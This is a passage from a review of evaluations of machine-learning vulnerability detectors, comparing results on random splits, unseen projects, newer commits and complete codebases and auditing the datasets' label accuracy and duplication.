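Chen and colleagues suspected that their models had learned coding habits specific to the training projects. Splitting the data by project removes such clues, but not clues that run through the whole dataset. The results in *Addressing the C/C++ Vulnerability Datasets Limitation* (Curto, Giordano and Indelicato, 2025) suggest that BigVul contains dataset-wide clues.

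The study fine-tuned CodeBERTa, a compact model with 84 million parameters, on BigVul, DiverseVul, MegaVul (a newer dataset drawn from 992 repositories) and all three combined. For each, it compared performance on a random split with performance on projects left out of training. It also trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the other two combined.

| Training data | F1, random split | F1, unseen projects | Recall, random split | Recall, unseen projects | F1, other two datasets |
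|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 83.4% | 79.9% | 85.7% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| DiverseVul | 28.5% | 12.8% | 41.7% | 10.8% | 46.2% |
| MegaVul | 49.8% | 25.2% | 44.6% | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| All three | 53.9% | 26.2% | 64.8% | 20.8% | – |

On DiverseVul and MegaVul, F1 roughly halved on unseen projects. On BigVul it fell by only 3.5 points, but the same model dropped to 14.2% on the other two datasets. A model that had learned to recognise vulnerabilities should have kept more of its ability. The drop suggests that the model had instead learned how BigVul's vulnerable and harmless examples differ because of how they were collected, which would help it on any project inside BigVul but not outside it.

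The DiverseVul model did better on the other datasets than on its own random split, probably because the datasets share code. When Curto and colleagues merged the three datasets, they removed about 27% of the entries as exact duplicates. They don't describe removing duplicates before the cross-dataset tests, so a model may have been trained on some of its test functions.

They conclude that merging datasets improves generalisation significantly. The evidence for unseen projects is weak, because the merged model's F1 of 26.2% is one point higher than that of the model trained on MegaVul alone, and the two models were tested on different held-out projects.

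A change in prevalence can also make a drop in precision look smaller, the opposite of its effect on NatGen in Chen and colleagues' held-out projects. By the same calculation as for NatGen, about 8% of the functions in MegaVul's unseen projects were vulnerable, against 5% in its random split. CodeBERTa's precision fell from 56% on the random split to 39% on the unseen projects, but it would have fallen to about 29% if prevalence had stayed the same.

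### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A separately checked test set is one way to avoid the peculiarities of a single dataset. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built one called BenchVul, which covers the 25 weakness types ranked most dangerous by MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. For each type, it has 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 repaired versions.

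The real examples come from seven public datasets, from which the team removed duplicates and unrelated changes. They kept only flaws that a reader can recognise from the function alone. Where a flaw type had too few real examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote new pairs and GPT-4o checked them. Seven independent researchers reviewed a sample of 275 pairs and judged 253 (92%) correct.

The team trained six models, from CodeBERT to the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on each dataset in turn and compared their accuracy on that dataset's test portion and on BenchVul. Guessing would score 50%. When trained on BigVul, UniXcoder, a code model similar to CodeBERT, scored 77.6% on BigVul's test functions and 51.9% on BenchVul. When trained on CVEfixes, another collection built from CVE records, it scored 71.3% on the CVEfixes test portion and 60.7% on BenchVul.

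After training on BigVul, UniXcoder failed in the opposite way from NatGen. It caught 91% of the vulnerable functions in BenchVul, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 87% of the repaired ones. A detector can therefore either miss vulnerable functions or flag safe ones on unfamiliar code, and its false-positive rate on familiar code doesn't predict which.

Li, Bui and colleagues also built a training set, TitanVul, by having language-model agents review the fixes in the seven datasets and discard those that didn't repair a real, self-contained flaw. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 58.4% on that dataset's own test functions and 76.7% on BenchVul. On the C and C++ part of BenchVul, it caught 56% of the vulnerable functions and, by the same calculation, flagged about 10% of the repaired ones. When trained on PrimeVul instead, it caught 82% but flagged about 40%. If those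 rates held in a repository where 1% of functions are vulnerable, even the TitanVul version would have a precision of only about 5.5%.

The choice of model mattered as much as the data. CodeBERT, trained on the same TitanVul functions, found 2.4% of the vulnerable functions in BenchVul. UniXcoder's accuracy also varied by type of flaw, from 58% on use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, to 93% on SQL and command injection. A use-after-free error often involves code in several functions, whereas an injection flaw can be contained in one.

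These results measure generalisation to unseen datasets more than to unseen projects. The team removed test functions from the training data but not the projects they came from, so the training and test data can contain code from the same repository. BenchVul and TitanVul also share source datasets and favour self-contained flaws, which probably helps explain why the TitanVul models did better on BenchVul than on their own test data. Adding synthetic training examples raised UniXcoder's accuracy further, to 87.4%, but the same generator had written part of the test set, so some of the gain may come from learning the generator's style.

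Testing on a second dataset does not guarantee that the code is new either. Li, Bui and colleagues found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions also appear in DiverseVul. Datasets also differ in labelling rules, class balance and vulnerability types, as *From Lab to Reality* points out, so a drop in performance from one to another combines these effects with the effect of changing projects.

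Viet, Kim and Quang (2026), in *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested models on code that differed more from their training data. They trained on Devign and tested on Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs curated by the US standards agency NIST, then trained on Juliet and tested on Devign. They also trained on BigVul and tested on code linked to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of flaws.

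F1 fell by between 0.10 and 0.29 for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT (a version that also learns how data moves between variables) and two older methods that mainly count words. The steepest drop was from Juliet's artificial code to Devign's real code. GraphCodeBERT lost the least in most settings. In a separate test, Viet and colleagues sorted test functions by how far they lay from the training data. From the nearest group to the farthest, the share of unfamiliar words rose from 7% to 25%, GraphCodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.69, and the weaker word-counting model's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.48.

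The direction of these results is plausible, but their sizes deserve little weight. The authors define the gap as a model's score on its own training dataset minus its score elsewhere, but they subtract all of a model's scores from a single baseline, even when the training dataset differs. XGBoost's largest gap, 0.29, for example, compares a version trained on BigVul with one trained on Juliet. CodeBERT's baseline F1 of 0.79 is lower than both its precision (0.83) and its recall (0.81), which is impossible for a harmonic mean of the two. That F1 is also far above the 0.55 that Steenhoek and colleagues obtained when they reproduced CodeBERT on Devign.

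### Project splits with large language models

Szolnoki and Antal ran the closest successor to Chen and colleagues' test, using Java code. They fine-tuned four models and compared a random split with a split by project. On the project split, UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.446 to 0.298 and GraphCodeBERT's from 0.343 to 0.256. The F1 of DeepSeek-Coder, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 0.341 to 0.062, so size alone did not prevent the drop.

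CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.422 to zero because it labelled every method in the unseen projects harmless. It still ranked vulnerable methods about as well as UniXcoder did, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.347 against UniXcoder's 0.346, but none of its scores reached the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would have restored some recall, but a user with no labelled code from the new project wouldn't know how far to lower it. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), a study of systems software, the older graph network DeepWukong also labels every sample safe.

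Szolnoki and Antal also prompted eight language models, without fine-tuning, on 200 methods from the unseen projects. GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 0.419, and Claude Sonnet 4 was second at 0.416. DeepSeek-Coder-v2 had the lowest, at 0.146, and its decisions were worse than chance. The best scores are higher than those of the fine-tuned models, but the fine-tuned models were tested on all 4,167 test methods, so the results aren't directly comparable. If the 200 methods have the same share of vulnerable methods as the dataset, only about 34 are vulnerable, and one or two different answers could change the order of the top models. The prompted models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

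Ievtushenko and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-Coder on the same data, then tested them on 845 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Because half the functions are vulnerable, prevalence does not skew the results, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The pairs cover only memory and resource errors in C and C++, and about 148 of them come from projects left out of training, such as the database PostgreSQL.

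Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points, towards chance, as test functions became less similar to the training data. Performance dropped more on projects withheld from training than on flaws disclosed later or unfamiliar kinds of fix. Flaws disclosed in 2024 were farther from the training data than the withheld projects were, by the study's measure, yet the models handled them better, so distance alone doesn't predict the drop.

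False alarms on repaired code followed a clearer pattern. When repaired functions were ranked by how close they lay to vulnerable training examples, the false-positive rate was 9.4% in the furthest tenth and 58.8% in the closest. Repaired functions look almost identical to vulnerable ones, so ordinary harmless code might raise fewer false alarms. The test was also easier than a real scan, because for functions longer than 1,500 characters the models received only the changed lines and the code around them, which nobody can pick out before the flaw is known.

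*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tests current language models and a system called VulnLens, in which GPT-5.4 writes explanations of each function and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on PrimeVul then classifies it. The test set has 500 functions from another dataset, SecVulEval, half of them vulnerable. VulnLens caught 64.8% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 32.0% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted directly, caught 34.8% and flagged 17.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 49.8%, no better than guessing.

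VulnLens has a much higher F1 (65.8% against 45.8%), but recall divided by the false-positive rate is 2.0 for both systems, so an alert from either one only doubles the odds that a function is vulnerable. In a repository where 1% of functions are vulnerable, about 2% of alerts would be real. The evaluation excluded functions that appear word for word in PrimeVul but did not exclude other functions from the same projects, so the result may still be optimistic for a new repository.

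### Which projects, which labels, and what the model has already read

A detector's score on a project split can depend on which projects are held out. Steenhoek and colleagues reproduced LineVul, a transformer, with an F1 of 92% on BigVul's random split, but its scores varied widely across their five draws of unseen projects. They also cite an earlier study that held out one project at a time and found only a slight decline. Chen and colleagues drew their 95 projects only once. These make up 15% of the projects in the merged datasets but contain 898 vulnerable functions, only about 3% of the vulnerable code. The draw probably left the largest projects, such as Linux and Chrome, in the training data, so the result mostly applies to smaller projects.

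Label errors affect both random splits and splits by project. Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable from three of the five datasets that supplied their test projects, and found that only 36% were labelled correctly. Against such labels, even a perfect detector would appear to miss most vulnerabilities. The errors may also widen the gap between the splits. When a commit fixes a flaw and also tidies up several unrelated functions, those functions all get the same wrong label, and a random split can put some of them in training and others in the test set. A model can then raise its score by repeating an error it learned in training, but it has no chance to learn the errors in an unseen project.

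For a pre-trained model, "unseen" means only that the project supplied no labelled training examples. Chen and colleagues note that the pre-training data of code models such as CodeBERT and NatGen may include some of the test functions, but is unlikely to show which ones were vulnerable. The data used to pre-train models on general text could include a blog post explaining a particular flaw. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is rare but can't measure it.

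Their results allow a rough check of whether pre-training on a project's code helps a model detect vulnerabilities in it. PolyCoder was pre-trained on 147,095 popular GitHub repositories, including more than 24,000 in C or C++, so its training data probably included code from many of the 95 unseen projects. Its F1 on those projects was 11.39%, slightly below the 11.94% of CodeBERT, which was pre-trained on no C or C++. For models of that size, pre-training on the code brought no visible advantage.

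Larger language models memorise more of their training data, and that data is more recent. In a test set of recent Java flaws, Szolnoki and Antal found that 12% of the methods belonged to CVE records published before GPT-4o's training cutoff, and 59% to records published before Claude Sonnet 4's. If the models had been relying on memorised flaws, they should have done worse on methods from later records. But GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.488 on the whole sample to 0.528 on the later flaws, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.444 to 0.480, while DeepSeek-v3's fell slightly. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the earlier flaws were harder. With only 200 methods, differences this small could also be due to chance.

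CVE publication dates are an imperfect way to separate training data from test data. Maintainers often commit a fix before the CVE record appears, so a model's training data can include both the flawed function and its repair even when the record is newer than the training cutoff.

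## Tests on later code and on complete codebases

Detectors also perform poorly on projects they were trained on when the test uses code newer than the training data or includes all the harmless code a real scan would cover. In most such tests, either the detector misses about nine in ten vulnerabilities or more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. Nearly all the models tested are small by 2026 standards.

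### PrimeVul: training on older commits, testing on newer ones

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* introduced the PrimeVul dataset in 2024 in response to doubts about older ones. In BigVul's usual split, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions, and in a random split of CVEfixes, 18.9% were. PrimeVul merges four earlier collections and keeps one copy of each function, ignoring differences in spaces and line breaks. It labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only function that a security fix changed, or if the CVE description pointed to it. Human reviewers who checked samples of 50 agreed with 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second.

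PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions, a ratio of roughly 1 to 32. The oldest 80% of the samples are for training and the newest 10% are for testing. All functions from one commit are in the same split. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones.

The team trained five models on BigVul and on PrimeVul. StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 have seven billion parameters, and the other three have 125 million or fewer.

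| Model | F1, trained and tested on BigVul | F1, trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | F1, trained and tested on PrimeVul | VD-S, trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.93% | 5.82% | 19.70% | 89.93% |
| CodeBERT | 62.88% | 4.49% | 20.86% | 88.78% |
| UniXcoder | 65.46% | 1.94% | 21.43% | 89.21% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26% | 3.09% | 18.05% | 89.64% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30% | 1.91% | 19.61% | 91.51% |

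StarCoder2's published percentages fit the following counts. After training on BigVul, it found 12 of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable test functions and raised 71 false alerts. After training on PrimeVul, it found 85 and raised 162. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%) than in BigVul (about 6%), but this difference alone would have lowered the BigVul-trained model's F1 only from 68% to about 56%.

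VD-S, the share of vulnerabilities missed at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, is close to 90% for every model. This rate allows 126 false alerts. At that limit, CodeBERT would find 78 vulnerable functions and CodeGen2.5 would find 59, so about a third of their alerts would be correct.

These results don't isolate the effect of time, because PrimeVul differs from BigVul in its labels, duplicates and prevalence of flaws as well as its dates, and the team didn't test a random split of PrimeVul for comparison. *Two Views, One Fix* found that the mix of flaw types also differs between PrimeVul's older and newer parts. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested later flaws separately, and their models' performance fell less on those than on withheld projects.

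PrimeVul's split may also still be too easy, because it removes exact copies but not near-copies. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) measure near-copies in VulSpot, a dataset they update monthly, counting two functions as near-copies if at least 80% of their five-token sequences match. When VulSpot's C and C++ functions are assigned to the training and test sets at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions have a near-copy in the training set, usually their own repaired version. When whole commits are assigned at random, 16% do. PrimeVul keeps commits together, so the 16% figure is the better guide to it. Nobody has measured how much these near-copies raise detectors' scores.

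Newer time splits can consist mostly of Linux kernel flaws, because the kernel's developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and now issue thousands a year. Only 337 of the 1,548 vulnerable functions in VulSpot's time-ordered test set come from other projects. Testing a detector on the newest flaws would mostly measure how well it works on the kernel, so Ouchebara and Dupont also offer a version that caps the number of recent kernel CVEs.

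### Real-Vul: every function in ten projects

PrimeVul takes its harmless functions only from the commits it uses, so it leaves out most of each project's code. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) built Real-Vul to include all of that code, in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. (The first author is not the Chakraborty who led the work on ReVeal.) They took the ten projects with the most vulnerable functions in BigVul, including Chromium, the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and OpenSSL. They sorted each project's vulnerable functions by fix date and used the earliest 80% for training and the rest for testing.

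They then copied each repository twice, once just after the last training fix and once just after the last test fix. FFmpeg's copies date from May 2018 and August 2019. They labelled every function in a copy that didn't match a known vulnerable function "uncertain" instead of "harmless", because it might contain an unreported flaw.

The paper gives two incompatible sizes for the dataset. Its list of projects adds up to 270,919 functions, of which 5,528 (2.0%) are vulnerable, but its text gives 913,249 uncertain functions and 1,110 vulnerable ones (0.12%) in the test set alone. The results for LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, agree with the text. LineVul found 90% of the vulnerable functions, about 1,000, and raised 114,629 false alerts, for a precision of 0.9%. With that many false alerts, its accuracy on 271,000 functions could not be as high as the published 89%.

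The team first tested three detectors as their developers had trained them, and a fourth, DeepWukong, after retraining it on BigVul because its original training data was synthetic code. The team then trained all four on Real-Vul, using equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions.

| Model | Precision / recall on its original dataset | Precision / recall on Real-Vul | False alerts on Real-Vul | Precision / recall after training on Real-Vul |
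|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87% / 98% | 1% / 87% | 439,494 | 1% / 53% |
| LineVul | 96% / 84% | 1% / 90% | 114,629 | 11% / 99% |
| ReVeal | 29% / 59% | 10% / 80% | 320,128 | 31% / 45% |
| IVDetect | 39% / 63% | 2% / 84% | 512,284 | 8% / 32% |

LineVul had the largest drop in precision, 95 points. On BigVul, where about 6% of functions are vulnerable, its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, the lower prevalence of vulnerabilities in Real-Vul would still have cut its precision from 96% to about 31%, but its false-positive rate also rose to about 12.6%. The lower prevalence and the detector's weaker performance each reduced the odds that an alert was correct by a factor of about 50.

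LineVul's recall of 90% on Real-Vul is probably too high. Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul, and this version of LineVul was trained on a random 80% of BigVul, so its training data probably included most of them.

The other rows are less reliable. ReVeal's recall and its 320,128 false alerts would give a precision of 0.3%, not the published 10%, and IVDetect's numbers are inconsistent in the same way. DeepWukong classifies program fragments, several per function, so its false alerts can't be compared with LineVul's.

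When trained on all of Real-Vul's training data, DeepWukong and LineVul flagged nothing and had an accuracy of 99%. When trained on balanced data, LineVul reached 99% recall with a false-positive rate of about 1%. Such high recall is hard to believe for flaws fixed after the training period. The vulnerable functions came from BigVul and the uncertain ones from the team's own copies of the repositories, so LineVul may have separated the two groups by differences in how their code was extracted.

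The team also fine-tuned the larger language models CodeLlama and Mixtral, and reported precisions of 34% and 38%. The models' accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 13% of the test functions were vulnerable, a hundred times the prevalence in the full test set. These precisions therefore can't be applied to a scan of complete codebases.

### How many false positives could be real flaws

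The main objection to these tests concerns the label "uncertain". If some of the functions a detector flags contain undiscovered flaws, its precision is higher than the published figure.

Some functions that datasets label harmless are in fact vulnerable. In *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?*, Le, Du and Babar (2024) traced 24,871 vulnerable functions in BigVul and Devign back to the commits that introduced the flawed lines. They counted every version between that commit and the fix as vulnerable. In one FFmpeg function, an uninitialised variable survived 5,121 days and 258 changes to the surrounding code. The datasets had labelled 5,070 of these older versions harmless, 519 in BigVul (0.3% of its functions labelled harmless) and 4,551 in Devign (19%). They checked 140 of the traced versions by hand and judged 6.4% of them not to be vulnerable.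 The method finds only flaws that somebody later fixed, so the true number is higher.

If a test set contains u undiscovered vulnerable functions for every known one, and the detector flags both kinds equally often, its true precision is 1 + u times the published figure. The total number of alerts stays the same, but the number of real ones grows by that factor. By Le and colleagues' count, u is about 0.09 in BigVul. At that value, the precision of StarCoder2 on PrimeVul would rise from 34% to about 38%, and LineVul's on Real-Vul would stay below 1%. For half of LineVul's alerts to be real, u would have to be about 57, which would mean that about 7% of all functions in those ten projects have undiscovered vulnerabilities.

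The kernel's new CVE policy suggests that u can be much larger than 0.09. VulSpot contains about 12,000 vulnerable kernel functions, whereas Real-Vul has 1,477. Even if all 12,000 were already in Real-Vul's test copy, which is far too generous an assumption, and LineVul flagged 90% of them, its precision would be about 10%. It would also have flagged more than 11% of the harmless functions. Undiscovered flaws could therefore raise the precision of the worst results tenfold, but those detectors would still be imprecise.

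Vulnerable functions mislabelled as harmless would barely change VD-S. If 0.3% of the PrimeVul test functions labelled harmless were really vulnerable, a model that finds one flaw in ten would have flagged about 9 of them, so about 9 of its 126 alerts counted as false would be correct. Correcting the labels could also lower recall, because detectors learn from the kinds of flaw that people have already found and may miss other kinds more often. If they do, their true recall is lower than published.

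### Checking every commit

Just-in-time detectors judge each commit as a developer submits it. Their usual test sets contain only commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability, although more than nine in ten real commits do neither. Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) included these ordinary commits in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*. They collected 1,081,882 commits from FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, then trained and tested detectors on each project separately, using the newest commits for testing. Unfamiliar projects therefore can't explain any loss in performance.

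The study used known fixes to find the commits that introduced flaws. Kernel developers often name the faulty commit in the message of the fix. For FFmpeg, an algorithm traced the repaired lines back to the commit that added them. The study tested eight detectors, ranging from a model that uses only the number of added lines to JITFine, which combines CodeBERT with information such as the commit author's experience. One of the eight needed too much computation to run on the kernel.

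The table shows results averaged across the detectors. The middle row gives the share of dangerous commits in each test set, which is also the area under the precision–recall curve expected from random ranking.

| | FFmpeg, fixing and introducing commits only | FFmpeg, all commits | Linux, fixing and introducing commits only | Linux, all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.833 | 0.091 | 0.805 | 0.016 |
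| Random ranking | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.853 | 0.641 |

The paper emphasises the 98% fall on Linux, from 0.805 to 0.016, but the score for random ranking also falls by 98%, because only 922 of the 157,961 Linux test commits introduced a known flaw. (The paper gives the kernel's ratio of dangerous to safe commits as both 1:217 and 1:127, while its test-set counts give 1:170.) The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is better evidence that the detectors themselves became worse. On Linux, it fell more than halfway from its starting value towards 0.5, the value for random guessing. A likely reason is that fixes are easy to recognise, for instance from their messages, so detectors can score well on the usual test by using signals that don't help with ordinary commits.

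SimCom, which averages a decision tree and a neural network, scored highest on both projects, but only 0.031 on Linux. JITFine, the best detector on FFmpeg in the usual test, scored 0.005 on Linux, no better than chance.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried five standard ways of training on rare cases, most of which changed little. With focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, neither of the two detectors they tried it on flagged any commits correctly. The exception was discarding safe commits until the two classes were equal, which raised DeepJIT, a neural network, from 0.005 to 0.160 on Linux. Its F1 there was still 0.012, about what it would get by flagging every commit, so it had learned to rank commits but its threshold did not usefully separate vulnerable commits from safe ones. On PrimeVul, giving vulnerable functions more weight raised UniXcoder's F1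 by about three points at most and left its VD-S near 90%.

Even this test gives the detectors information they would not have in use. The authors gathered fixes up to September 2024 and traced them back before dividing the commits by date, so a fix from 2024 can label a much older training commit as dangerous, which a company training a detector at the time would not have known. *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative called real-world labelling, which uses only the flaws known at the time of training. It cites an earlier study by Jimenez and colleagues in which models trained this way had Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.08 on Linux, 0.22 on OpenSSL and 0.10 on the network analyser Wireshark, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In its own tests on two PHP applications, performance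 was also considerably lower in realistic settings.

Undiscovered flaws matter more here than in tests on older code because the test commits are the newest in the collection. Flaws survive for more than 1,000 days on average before someone fixes them, according to earlier research that Le and colleagues cite. Few commits are known to be dangerous, so a few hundred more would matter, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels would hardly change the results because safe commits are so numerous. If there were as many undiscovered dangerous commits as known ones, and the detectors ranked them equally well, precision would double at every threshold. The Linux average would then be about 0.03.

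### Flaws disclosed after training

*From Lab to Reality* (2025) tests detectors on flaws disclosed after the detectors' training data was collected. Its test set, VentiVul, covers 200 CVEs disclosed from 1 May 2025 onwards. The researchers checked CVE records by hand in date order and kept the first 100 each from Linux and Chromium that met their criteria. They then extracted all 13,326 functions in the affected files, of which 263 (2.0%) are vulnerable.

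ReVeal and LineVul were trained on each of four older datasets in turn, then run on VentiVul without further training. The four datasets were BigVul, Devign, Juliet (artificial programs) and ICVul (a filtered collection of real fixes).

| Training data | ReVeal precision | ReVeal recall | LineVul precision | LineVul recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 2.05% | 61.83% | 2.25% | 81.37% |
| Devign | 1.97% | 99.24% | 2.00% | 100% |
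| BigVul | 5.25% | 24.43% | 3.81% | 34.98% |
| ICVul | 1.77% | 93.89% | 2.21% | 65.02% |

Six of the eight versions were hardly more precise than flagging every function, which would give a precision of 2.0%. LineVul trained on Devign found every vulnerability because it flagged nearly every function, and its accuracy was 3.4%. ReVeal trained on BigVul was the most precise, with about 18 false alerts for each real one. ReVeal's percentages cover only 131 vulnerable functions, half the total, because its software couldn't process the rest.

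LineVul had an F1 of 91% on BigVul's own test data, which includes Linux and Chromium code. On VentiVul, it caught at least one vulnerable function in 76 of the 100 Chromium CVEs and in none of the Linux ones. Le and colleagues left Chromium out of their study because earlier work had found that most of the fixing commits BigVul lists for Chromium were wrong. LineVul may therefore have learned to treat Chromium code as vulnerable rather than to recognise flaws.

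The study also included four prompted language models with 16 to 32 billion parameters, each given one function at a time. The highest F1 was 5.4%, from Mistral Small with a few worked examples in the prompt, compared with 3.9% for flagging every function. That model caught at least one vulnerable function in 46% of the CVEs. No trained or prompted model correctly classified both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function in more than 6% of pairs. The newest of these language models dates from April 2025 and was run with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Answers were limited to 384 tokens. These scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about agents that can open other files.

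Unlabelled vulnerabilities don't explain these poor results either. If 0.3% of the functions labelled harmless in VentiVul were vulnerable, as in BigVul, and LineVul trained on BigVul had flagged all of them, its precision would rise only from 3.8% to about 6%.

VentiVul can't test newer language models in the same way, because their training data may include the 2025 disclosures. VulSpot's monthly updates should keep supplying flaws that a given model can't have seen, but Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet published detector scores on it.

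## Data audits and controlled tests of what detectors learn

Chen and colleagues could only guess why their detectors missed most of the vulnerabilities in unseen projects. Researchers have since looked for the cause by checking training labels by hand and by changing a detector's input to see whether its answer depends on the flaw. They found that many labels are wrong and that most of the tested models give nearly the same answers before and after the flaw is repaired. It is less clear which cues the models use instead, and none of these studies measures how much of the drop in performance on unseen projects each problem causes.

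### How often a "vulnerable" label is right

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* compares the label accuracy of the main datasets. Three people read samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable, along with the fixing commit, the CVE record and the developers' discussion. They rejected a label if the commit fixed no security flaw, if it changed the function only to fit a repair elsewhere, or if the flaw was spread over several functions. The figures for the BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul datasets come from Chen and colleagues' single sample of 50 functions across all three, so each rests on fewer than 50.

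In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) re-audited three of the datasets, using 100 functions from each. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on the audit and agreed on 82% of the functions before discussing the rest.

| Dataset | Source of the "vulnerable" labels | Correct, samples of up to 50 | Correct, samples of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Functions checked by hand | 94% | – |
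| PrimeVul | Two stricter automatic rules | 86% and 92% | – |
| DiverseVul | Fixing commits | 60% | 65% |
| CVEfixes | Fixing commits | 51.7% | – |
| CrossVul | Fixing commits | 47.8% | – |
| BigVul | Fixing commits | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | Commits classified by hand | 24% | 47% |

SVEN is accurate but small, with 1,606 functions and nine types of weakness.

In a third audit of Devign, Risse and Böhme (2023, *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*) confirmed 68 of 100 labels, rejected 23 and left 9 undecided. Chance alone can't explain the range from 24% to 68% across audits, since the Wilson intervals for the lowest and highest estimates (about 14% to 37% and 58% to 76%) don't overlap. The auditors probably differed over what counts as a vulnerable function, for instance when a flaw involves several functions. The percentages are therefore rough,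 but every audit found at least 23% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels to be wrong.

Risse and colleagues found 146 wrong labels and recorded why each was wrong. In 71 cases, the function had changed only to fit a repair made in another function. For example, fixing a buffer overflow may mean passing the buffer's size as an extra argument, so every function that calls the repaired one changes too, and the labelling rule marks them all as vulnerable. Another 34 wrong labels came from unrelated edits, such as changes to comments or spacing. The remaining 41 came from commits that had fixed no security flaw. Of these, 27 were in Devign, because its makers searched commit messages for security-related keywords and then misjudged many of the results.

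These errors limit what can be concluded from a high score. On a random split of BigVul, LineVul flagged 84% of the functions labelled vulnerable. If only 39% of those labels are right, as in the audited sample, more than half of those flagged functions (at least 45 of the 84 percentage points) had no flaw of their own. LineVul must therefore have learned some other feature that functions in security commits share. The audit doesn't identify this feature, but BigVul-trained models do poorly on other datasets, which suggests that it is specific to BigVul.

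Better labels alone did not solve the problem. Models trained on PrimeVul still missed about nine in ten vulnerable functions.

### Copied and contradictory examples

A model can classify a test function correctly by memorisation when the function is an exact copy of one in the training set. If c is the share of vulnerable test functions that are copies, and the model recognises all of them, its measured recall is c + (1 − c)r, where r is its recall on new functions. In CVEfixes, where c is 18.9%, a detector that finds 10% of new vulnerable functions would have a measured recall of 27%.

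Copies matter much less for a detector that scores well. In BigVul, where c is 12.7%, LineVul's recall of 84% would fall only to about 82% without the copies. So exact copies can't explain the high scores on BigVul, although near-copies and functions repaired in the same commit may raise them further.

A simple search for duplicates can miss some copies. Chen and colleagues removed identical functions from DiverseVul, but 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still match a training function when differences in spacing are ignored. Some copies in Devign exist because two commits fixed the same CVE.

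Other functions appear with both labels. In the Real-Vul study, Chakraborty and colleagues explain how this happens using a file that contains functions A and B. One commit repairs only B, so the dataset labels A harmless. When a later commit repairs A, the dataset labels the same text vulnerable. They found that 15% of the vulnerable samples in ReVeal's dataset also appear among its harmless ones. A model that gives the same answer to the same text is marked wrong on one of the two copies. If it flags A both times, the evaluation counts one correct flag as a false positive.

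In the commits that *Calibration Without Comprehension* examined from PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul's training data, there were 51 functions labelled safe for each flawed function listed under the same CVE. This conflict is less serious than a double label, because the functions are different and the model normally doesn't see the CVE number. The study also checked the recorded weakness types of 281 samples by hand and found about 30% of them wrong. These errors mainly harm models trained to name or look for a particular weakness.

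### Testing a vulnerable function against its repair

PrimeVul's paired test gives a model a vulnerable function and its repaired version, one at a time. The test set has 564 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Both right:** the model flags the vulnerable version and passes the repaired one.
- **Both flagged:** it calls both versions vulnerable.
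- **Neither flagged:** it calls both versions harmless.
- **Reversed:** it passes the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

Recall is the share of pairs that are "both right" plus the share that are "both flagged", and the false-positive rate on repaired code is the share "both flagged" plus the share "reversed". Recall minus the false-positive rate therefore equals the share "both right" minus the share "reversed". This difference, calculated from the published shares, is zero for a model that can't tell the two versions apart, however often it flags code.

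| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 1.8% | 11.3% | 86.2% | 0.7% | 1.1 points |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| CodeGen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 2.0% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 points |
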